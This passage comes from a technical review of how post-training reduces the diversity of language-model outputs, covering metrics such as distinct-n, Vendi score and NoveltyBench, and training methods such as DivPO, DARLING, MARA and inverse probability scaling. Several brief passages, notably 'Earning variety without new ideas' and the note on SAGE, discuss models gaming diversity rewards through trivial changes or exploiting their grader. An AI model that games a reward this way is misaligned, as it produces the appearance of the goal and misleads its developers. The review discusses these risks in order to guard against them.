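In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of supervised fine-tuning with training on a preference model's scores. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on summaries of Reddit posts, then trained that model further on preference scores, with β = 0.05. Both models wrote 16 summaries for each of 500 posts.

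After the preference training, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and in their embeddings, but a measure of whether they implied or contradicted one another did not change meaningfully. GPT-4, used as the judge, rated the summaries higher in quality than before.

Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. The preference model alone can't explain this, because using it to pick the best of 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model didn't make summaries of different posts more alike on the same measures.

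When Kirk and colleagues raised β, both quality and variety fell, although in theory a larger β should preserve more variety by keeping the model closer to its starting point. In early tests on general instructions, they also found no meaningful difference in variety between the two kinds of training. They suspect that their measures don't work well on longer answers.

#### Which stage loses the most

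Kirk and colleagues compared two stages of training in an old model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed Olmo 3, a newer model family, from the base model through every later stage. The researchers tested 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. They took 16 answers per prompt and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings.

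The family has three branches: Think, Instruct and RL-Zero. Think was trained on 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and was trained on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both were then trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, followed by reinforcement learning. RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

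| Branch | Supervised fine-tuning | Training on preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

On average, most of the loss of variety came from supervised fine-tuning, before any grader had scored the model's answers. But reinforcement learning had a large effect in some cases. On a set of grade-school math problems, Instruct lost 37% of the base model's variety in that stage alone.

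The 93% for RL-Zero also doesn't show that training on a score is harmless in open-ended work, because none of its versions received a reward for creative writing. Their stories were almost as varied as the base model's but no better, winning about half of the comparisons with it. Think and Instruct won more than 97% of their comparisons with the base model, but the number of effectively different stories in a set of 16 fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for each of them.

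The score for varied wording in Think's stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who counted only distinct phrases would have concluded that the stories had become more varied.

Some of the lost variety was mistakes. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues compared the loss among all answers with the loss among correct ones. The share of the loss that remained among correct answers was 83% on a test of following precise instructions, 57–64% in mathematics, 38% on one coding benchmark and under 10% on HumanEval, although Think's correct HumanEval solutions were very similar by a measure of program structure. This comparison is hard to make for stories because there is no way to check which ones are mistakes.

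The researchers also made the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning first. Accuracy fell, but variety hardly changed, except for a small gain in stories. The narrowing therefore seems to come from the models themselves, not the format of their answers.

#### Repeated attempts at a problem

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, gives indirect evidence of variety. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on pass-or-fail rewards. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but in mathematics the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128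 attempts.

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 5%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 7.5% to 45%, but average pass@100 falls from over 99% to 50% because the trained model never solves B.

With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved in one benchmark. The base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25.

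Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but doesn't add new ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for training that follows a curriculum. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) confirm that pass@k often falls as pass@1 rises, but they raised both in mathematics and database queries by changing the penalty. Training on pass-or-fail rewards therefore doesn't have to lower pass@k. Yue and colleagues' models were small by current standards, so their conclusion may not apply to the strongest models of 2026.

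### Models that are too varied

All these comparisons measure a model against an earlier version of itself. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) instead compares models with people, and finds that models' answers can be either less varied or more varied than people's.

The study measured the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match, then divided the model's probability by the human probability. If people split evenly between two options, two random people agree half the time. If a model picks one option 90% of the time, two of its answers match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), for a ratio of 1.64. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied.

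The researchers had four small instruction-trained models play people from particular demographic groups and answer questions from three large opinion surveys. Three of the models were too uniform on every survey, with median ratios from 1.6 to 2.9, and the fourth was closer to the human level of variety. The models also wrote Python programs, which the researchers compared with accepted human solutions by similarity of structure instead of exact matches. The ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with both Gemma models too uniform and both Qwen models too varied.

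Some of the models' extra variety may be errors, because the human programs were all correct while the models' programs only had to be valid Python. The study also didn't compare the models with their base versions, so the models may have lost variety in training even though their programs were more varied than people's.

Further fine-tuning on human answers moved the models toward the human level, whether they had started above or below it. After about 3,000 examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. Smaller amounts of data sometimes moved a model further from the human level. The model that had started closest to it reached a ratio of 2.22 on one survey before the ratio fell back toward 1.

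Supervised fine-tuning can preserve the variety of people's answers because it trains the model to match the whole distribution of answers in the data, including the rare ones. Skobelev and colleagues proved that the chance of two answers matching differs between the model and people by at most the square root of the KL divergence between their distributions, so a model that imitates people closely enough must also be about as varied as they are. Maximizing a score doesn't guarantee this.

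### Data, objective or optimizer

The largest loss in the Olmo study came from data, since Think lost 62% of the base model's variety by learning from two teachers. Training on a score may have contributed indirectly, because Think may have copied a narrowness that one teacher, DeepSeek-R1, acquired during reinforcement learning with GRPO.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine when and how sharply a model loses variety, but not how much remains at the end, since Think and Instruct finished at 38% and 34%. They suspect that only a different training method would raise that level. But Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model, which may partly explain why the two finished at similar levels.

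When the reward is a preference model's score, the objective alone can cause collapse. It can turn a 60 to 40 split into 98 to 2 even with unbiased raters, broad data and a working optimizer. The data still influence which answer becomes dominant, and typicality bias favors the one the model already gives most often.

Researchers disagree about how much the form of the penalty matters. The usual KL penalty averages over the new model's answers, so it barely penalizes the model for dropping an answer it used to give. Li and colleagues blame this for part of the loss of variety, and say that without the penalty nothing stops the drift. They prefer penalties that average over the starting model's answers, which penalize dropping an answer heavily. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that reversing the KL penalty doesn't solve the problem in theory. Answers with equal scores still keep their old odds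 relative to each other, and a small β still concentrates probability on the highest-scoring answers. Both could be right, because GX-Chen and colleagues analyze the ideal end point of training, while Li and colleagues' results come from real training that stops before it.

When training uses pass-or-fail rewards and a KL penalty, the optimizer and the limits of the model are more likely causes of narrowing than the objective, because the objective's ideal solution keeps the relative probabilities of correct answers the same as in the starting model. Kirk and colleagues' result with a larger KL penalty weight (β) also suggests that something besides the objective contributed to the narrowing, although their reward was a preference score.

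Researchers could separate these causes by training the same model twice on the same prompts, once with a preference model's original scores and once with equal scores for equally good answers. Any extra loss of variety in the first run would come from the small differences in score. Viswanathan and colleagues did something similar by merging scores too close to distinguish, but they measured only the trained models' accuracy.

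## Scoring and rewarding a set of answers for its variety

To stop training from narrowing a model's answers, developers need to score the variety of a whole set of answers. The score depends heavily on what counts as a difference.

### Differences in wording

*Distinct-n* measures how rarely a set of answers repeats its n-grams (runs of n words):

distinct-n = (different n-grams in the set) / (all n-grams in the set)

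*Self-BLEU* is the average BLEU score of each answer when the other answers serve as its references. A lower score means more variety.

Here are two small sets of metaphors about time:

- Set A: "Time is a river", "Hours flow downstream", "The days drift seaward", "Our years run like water"
- Set B: "Time is a river", "Time is a thief", "Time is a glacier", "Time is a candle"

Each set has 16 words and 12 bigrams, but the scores are very different:

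| Measure | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Distinct-2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Self-BLEU-2 (lower is more varied) | 0 | 0.71 |
| Number of different comparisons | 1 | 4 |

Set A's wording is as varied as possible, but all four lines compare time to moving water. Someone looking for a fresh metaphor would get more from set B. A model rewarded for distinct-n could simply learn to use more synonyms. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, warn that n-gram counts are easy to game in this way. Distinct-n also tends to fall as answers get longer, because long texts repeat common words.

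### Differences in meaning

A common alternative is to convert the answers to embeddings and subtract their average cosine similarity from 1. This should give set A a low score, since its four answers are versions of one idea. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same prompt can have a similarity of about 0.7 even when their ideas differ.

The *Vendi score* turns similarities into an effective number of different answers. For n answers, it starts from a table K of all their pairwise similarities, in which each answer has a similarity of 1 with itself. If λ_1 … λ_n are the eigenvalues of K/n, then:

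Vendi score = exp(−Σ_i λ_i × ln λ_i)

If any two answers are either identical or have nothing in common, each nonzero eigenvalue is the share of answers of one kind. A set of two river metaphors and two glacier metaphors scores 2, while a set of three river metaphors and one glacier metaphor scores 1.75 because it is less even.

Faults in the similarity measure affect the Vendi score. If the measure assigns every pair a similarity of 0.7, four different metaphors score only 2.2.

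Springer and colleagues instead had a language model label stories on eight attributes, including genre, location and the main character's name, and measured how evenly the labels were spread. The result is easier to interpret, but the model being graded could raise part of its score by changing only the names and places.

### Known answers and human answers

If a prompt has a known list of right answers, *coverage* is the share of that list that appears among a model's samples. It doesn't depend on how often each answer appears. If a model is asked to name a US state 100 times and answers California 51 times and every other state once, its coverage is 100%. The exponential of the entropy for the same samples is only about 13 effective answers. The Vendi score reduces to this measure when answers are either identical or unrelated. Wrong answers don't lower coverage either, so researchers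 usually report precision (the share of answers that are right) alongside it.

When no list exists, developers can compare a model's texts with texts written by people. *MAUVE* converts both sets of texts to embeddings, groups similar ones into clusters, and compares how each set is distributed across the clusters. A score near 1 means the distributions closely match. But if the comparison uses one text per prompt, a model could match people's overall range and still tell the same story every time it gets a particular prompt.

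Comparing answers with the right distribution can also reveal a bias that counting different answers would miss. In one example from *NoveltyBench*, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to roll an imaginary 20-sided die five times, and it answered 14, 17, 15, 17 and 13. These include four different numbers, but all five rolls fall between 13 and 17, which would happen only about once in 1,000 tries with a fair die.

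### Counting meaningfully different answers

*NoveltyBench* samples ten answers per prompt at a temperature of 1 and counts how many are different enough to benefit someone who has seen the others. A small language model, trained on 1,000 pairs that the researchers labeled by hand, compares each new answer with one randomly chosen member of each existing group. The answer joins the first group it matches, or starts a new one if it matches none.

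Of the 20 models tested in 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave an average of 1.76 different answers out of ten, GPT-4o gave 2.88, and the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B gave 6.74. Larger models were often less varied than smaller ones from the same family. Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the prompts, and their answers were more varied than those of most models.

The classifier agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 test pairs, though the paper's appendix gives 71%. If it were wrong in 20% of comparisons, independently and whether the answers were different or equivalent, it would count ten different answers as about 5.5 on average and ten equivalent ones as about 2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored below 2, so the classifier is probably wrong less often than that on near-copies. The count is more reliable for comparing models than for measuring how many different ideas a model produced.

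### Why only acceptable answers should count

Random strings of letters would do well on most of these measures. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore count variety only among answers that meet a standard of quality. In one version, the score for K answers is:

effective diversity = (number of different valid answers) / K

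They tested this on 108 open-ended programming tasks, in which a model gets a description of the input and writes any function that processes it. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two programs count as the same if they return the same outputs. For stories, GPT-4.1 mini judged both quality and similarity.

Weighting variety by quality changed which models looked more varied. When the researchers ignored quality, base models' stories were more varied than those of preference-tuned models by 4.58 standard deviations. With the weighting, the preference-tuned models scored higher by 1.53. The results for code were similar. The preference-tuned models' weighted scores were higher because they wrote many more valid programs. However, those programs were more repetitive than the valid programs from models that had only had supervised fine-tuning.

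A score that combines quality and variety can hide a loss of variety. Shypula and colleagues score two stories with qualities q_1 and q_2 as q_1 × q_2 × (1 − similarity). If each story has a quality of 0.5 and their similarity is 0.2, the pair scores 0.20. If each has a quality of 0.9 and their similarity is 0.7, the pair scores higher, at 0.24, although the stories are much more alike.

Another flaw in the published pairwise formula for code is that it counts a working program and a crashing one as fully different. A model that writes the same working program 32 times scores 0, but it would score 0.52 if half of those attempts crashed.

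#### Quality and variety in one score

*NoveltyBench* also combines the two, by imagining a user who looks at one answer after another and asks for the next with probability p, set to 0.8:

utility = (1 − p)/(1 − p^k) × Σ_i p^(i−1) × new_i × u_i

Here k is the number of answers, u_i is the quality of answer i from 1 to 10, and new_i is 1 if the answer differs from all earlier ones and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model gives two river metaphors of quality 8, then a glacier metaphor of quality 7 and a candle metaphor of quality 6. The set's utility is 5.3, compared with 2.7 for four river metaphors of quality 8. Llama 3.2 1B gave the largest number of different answers, but its utility was 2.81, lower than GPT-4o's 3.27.

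*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores a set of answers without an imaginary user. Its metric, *diversity coverage*, is the total quality of all the different answers divided by the highest possible total. The four metaphors in the example score (8 + 7 + 6)/40, or 53%.

Adding up the quality of answers allows many mediocre ones to outweigh fewer good ones. When 23 models each gave 50 answers per prompt, OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model, had the highest average score, 23.8%. It gave 42.6 different answers per prompt with an average quality of 3.0 out of 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 24.2 with an average quality of 5.0 and scored 20.8%. Counting only answers that meet a minimum quality would prevent this, but someone would have to choose the minimum.

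#### Why a higher temperature is not enough

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to get more varied answers, but many of the new ones are bad. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) measure the two effects separately. They define validity as the probability that a model's answer is acceptable, and diversity as the effective number of acceptable answers divided by the size of the acceptable set. If four metaphors are acceptable and a model's acceptable answers are split among them 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, the effective number is 2.8 and the diversity is 2.8 / 4 = 0.70.

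Across 14 models, acceptable next words did not reliably rank above unacceptable ones. A higher temperature therefore moves much of the probability to nonsense, while a strict cutoff removes good options. These losses multiply over a text. If a cutoff keeps 90% of the good continuations at each of 20 steps, only 12% of the good texts remain possible.

### Rewarding variety in training

Training on preference pairs normally teaches a model to prefer a high-scoring answer to a low-scoring one. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (DivPO) uses the rarest of the good answers as the preferred one and the most common of the poor answers as the rejected one. If a model writes five good river metaphors, one good glacier metaphor and two copies of a garbled line, DivPO trains it to prefer the glacier metaphor to the garbled line.

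A method called DARLING keeps reinforcement learning but multiplies each answer's quality by its variety. Suppose a model writes three river metaphors and one glacier metaphor, all with a quality of 1. Suppose also that an answer's variety is the share of the other answers that differ from it. Each river metaphor then scores 0.33 and the glacier scores 1. GRPO gives each river an advantage of −0.58 and the glacier +1.73. When a grader wrongly rejected the glacier, the advantages had the same sizes but the opposite signs.

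Multiplying quality by variety is safer than adding them, because an answer with no quality then earns nothing for being different. If the three river answers each had a quality of 0.6 and a variety of 0.33, and the fourth answer were nonsense with a quality of 0 and a variety of 1, adding would give each river answer 0.93 and the nonsense 1. Multiplying would give them 0.20 and 0.

#### Dividing the reward by frequency

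Sinha and colleagues correct the advantage that common answers gain from appearing in more samples. Their method, *inverse probability scaling*, divides an answer's reward by its share of the group:

new reward = r / max(share, ε)

The small number ε limits how much a rare answer can gain. Suppose eight samples contain five good rivers, two good glaciers and one failure. With ordinary pass-or-fail rewards, each good answer gets an advantage of +0.38. After scaling, each river's reward is 1.6 and each glacier's is 4, so the advantages are −0.32 for a river, +1.58 for a glacier and −1.58 for the failure. When rivers and glaciers are equally common and no sample fails, all the advantages are zero.

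The researchers tested the method on reasoning problems with a known set of right answers and measured what share of them the trained model found:

| Task | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Working out possible causes | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Reconstructing 3D shapes | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Finding logical rules | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are large but depend on the settings. On the first task, the result ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% across different group sizes and values of ε, and it did not improve steadily with either. The method also needs a rule for deciding when two answers are the same, which is easy to write for logical formulas but hard for stories.

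In theory, the method makes each answer's probability proportional to its reward. That suits pass-or-fail grades, but when answers are graded on a scale, a mediocre answer that scores 0.5 would still be half as likely as a perfect one.

#### Raising the reward of unlikely good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues start from the formula for the distribution that training aims for, in which two answers with equal scores keep their old odds. Two good answers become equally likely only if the less familiar one scores higher by the right amount. Their correction, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks a good answer z that the starting model already gives often. For every other good answer y, it sets:

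new reward(y) = R(z) + β × ln(p0(z) / p0(y))

As before, p0 is the starting model's probability and β is the weight of the KL penalty. Suppose the starting model writes the river, sculptor, glacier and candle metaphors with probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, and all score 1. With β = 0.1, the sculptor's reward rises by 0.09, the glacier's by 0.18 and the candle's by 0.25. The best distribution then gives each of the four metaphors a probability of 25%.

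GX-Chen and colleagues report more varied outputs with no loss of quality, both from language models on tasks with and without checkable answers and from a model that designs molecules.

MARA, however, evens out the probabilities of texts rather than ideas. Suppose the model can produce 100 good wordings of the river metaphor and ten of the glacier metaphor. If every wording is equally likely, about 91% of the answers will still use the river. Grouping the wordings first would fix this, but it requires a judge to decide which ones express the same idea, as inverse probability scaling does.

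#### Matching a distribution

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, add a second goal to GRPO. For each group of G sampled answers, they calculate a target share for every answer from its reward:

target_i = e^(r_i/α) / Σ_j e^(r_j/α)

The constant α controls how strongly the target favors higher rewards. With α = 0.5, three accepted answers and one rejected one have targets of 32% each and 4%. The researchers then compute how the model divides its own preference among the same answers, correcting for length, and penalize the average squared difference:

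penalty = (1/G) × Σ_i (target_i − model share_i)²

The model is now penalized for neglecting one accepted answer in favor of another. On optimization puzzles such as route planning, a measure of how close the solutions came to the best known ones rose from 40.1% with GRPO to 43.9%. This gain is in quality, so it is only indirect evidence that the model kept exploring different solutions. Accuracy in mathematics also rose by 2.0%.

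#### Keeping the variety of the base model

Springer and colleagues try to prevent this loss of variety during supervised fine-tuning. In pretraining, they put short notes on topic, genre and the like before each document, so the model learns to write such notes. In fine-tuning, they include the notes but don't train the model to predict them, so its range of topics stays close to that of the pretraining data. When the model answers a prompt, it first writes a note and then follows it.

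The method closed about 85% of the gap in variety between stories from a 2.5-billion-parameter base model and those from its fine-tuned version. It begins in pretraining, so using it to repair an existing model would be expensive.

### Earning variety without new ideas

Any reward for variety creates an incentive for a model to make changes that don't matter, such as changing a character's name, adding an irrelevant detail or switching to an odd format. The models that had to avoid the names they used most often did something similar when they began to invent names. The main defense is a classifier that recognizes equivalent answers, but a model in training could learn which trivial changes the classifier counts as real differences.

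Wrong answers are a more serious danger. Suppose seven of eight samples are correct and alike, and the eighth is a wrong answer that the grader accepts. With ordinary pass-or-fail rewards, all eight score 1 and the model learns nothing from the group, so the grading error is harmless. With inverse probability scaling and a small ε, the seven correct answers get an advantage of −0.38 each and the wrong one gets +2.65, which pushes the model strongly toward the wrong answer.

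DivPO, DARLING and MARA carry the same risk, because they all favor unusual answers that pass the grader, and graders are probably least reliable on those answers. Sinha and colleagues also warn that their method can preserve undesirable answers if the reward doesn't penalize them enough.

Multiplying by quality or setting a minimum score helps only to the extent that the quality grader is accurate. Limiting the bonus also helps. With ε = 0.2, the accepted wrong answer in the example would earn 5 instead of 8, though it would still have the highest advantage. Developers can check the result with a measure not used in training and have people read the rarest answers that passed.

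Loosening the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point is riskier. *SAGE*, a reinforcement learning paper (not the story interpretation benchmark of the same name), reviews methods that do this. They often raise pass@k but can also make training unstable, lower pass@1, or lead the model to exploit its grader.

### Asking for variety in the prompt

A prompt can bring out variety that a model still has, without any training. The simplest approach is to ask again. In *NoveltyBench*, telling a model to be original or rewording the request helped only slightly. But when three leading models of early 2025 could see their earlier answers and had to give a different one, they roughly matched the variety of the eight human writers.

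In *Verbalized Sampling*, the user asks a model for several answers at once, each with a probability, such as five jokes about coffee. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the method, argue that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical one, whereas a model asked for a distribution gives something like the range of jokes in its original training data.

In creative writing, Verbalized Sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety, measured with embeddings, as asking for one answer at a time. When asked directly for a story that begins "Without a goodbye", a model kept writing about a woman called Elara who had vanished from her bed. With Verbalized Sampling, it wrote stories about an email from a friend, the death of the last star and a DJ who collapsed mid-song.

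Part of this gain comes from asking for several answers, with or without probabilities. People rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One at a time | Five at once | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, almost all of the improvement came from requesting five. For poems and stories, the probabilities seem to have mattered more.

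In April 2026, Liu and colleagues found no overall benefit over asking a model to list every answer it can think of. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o on simple questions with known answers and on open-ended prompts. They put the request in either the user's message or the system prompt, which holds the model's general instructions. The table shows diversity coverage in percent, with 100 answers to each simple question and 200 to each open-ended prompt.

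| Request | Llama, simple | GPT-4o, simple | Llama, open-ended | GPT-4o, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List all, user's message | 92.4 | 92.8 | 26.1 | 24.8 |
| List all with probabilities, user's message | 93.8 | 87.2 | 23.8 | 19.6 |
| List all, system prompt | 83.0 | 76.3 | 24.6 | 16.9 |
| List all with probabilities, system prompt | 89.3 | 77.6 | 25.5 | 17.5 |

The last row, which is closest to the original Verbalized Sampling prompt, did worse in every column than a plain request in the user's message. But adding probabilities improved the system-prompt version in all four columns, by 0.6 to 6.3 points. Much of the shortfall therefore came from the placement and wording of the request. The two studies also measured different things, since diversity coverage includes quality and the comparison of ratings doesn't. Neither result shows how the methods compare on the strongest models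 of late 2026.

Liu and colleagues found that answers got worse as a list went on, and that listed answers were up to about 65% shorter than answers requested one at a time. Zhang and colleagues also saw some loss of quality with Verbalized Sampling, mainly in smaller models.

Prompting only partly restores the variety that models lose in preference training. On poems, Verbalized Sampling kept about 67% of a base model's variety after this training, compared with 24% for direct requests. Springer and colleagues found that asking for several stories in one conversation raised variety, but tuned models still varied less than their base versions.

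Developers can also use different models for different prompts. Liu and colleagues trained a small program to predict which of 18 models would give the best set of answers to each prompt. Using its predictions raised diversity coverage to 26.3%, from 23.8% for the best single model. Choosing the best model every time would have reached 33.0%.

### When one answer is better

*NoveltyBench* shows five examples of GPT-4o's answer when asked for the best car to buy in 2023, and all five recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Eight people named eight different cars. Each of them would probably repeat their own choice if asked again, so GPT-4o was about as consistent as one person. This consistency is a problem because millions of people may ask GPT-4o and get the same recommendation.

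Consistency matters more when a person acts on the answer. A patient who asks twice about a medicine and gets two different recommendations has reason to distrust both, even if a doctor would accept either. Zhang and colleagues say reliability should come first in areas such as healthcare and legal help.

Variety can also lower quality when acceptable answers are not equally good. Under the *NoveltyBench* utility formula, whether the variety is worth it depends on how likely the user is to ask for another answer. Suppose one model always gives the same answer of quality 9, and another gives four different answers, each of quality 7. The second model is more useful only if the chance that the user asks for another answer is above about 22%.

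A model could therefore give its most dependable answer by default and offer alternatives on request, as users can already get by asking for a list. That works less well for requests such as a random number or a nightly bedtime story, where people expect variety without asking for it. A developer who wants to reward variety only for suitable prompts must first identify those prompts. When GPT-4o sorted prompts for *NoveltyBench* by whether they allow varied answers, it agreed with human labels on 85 of 100.
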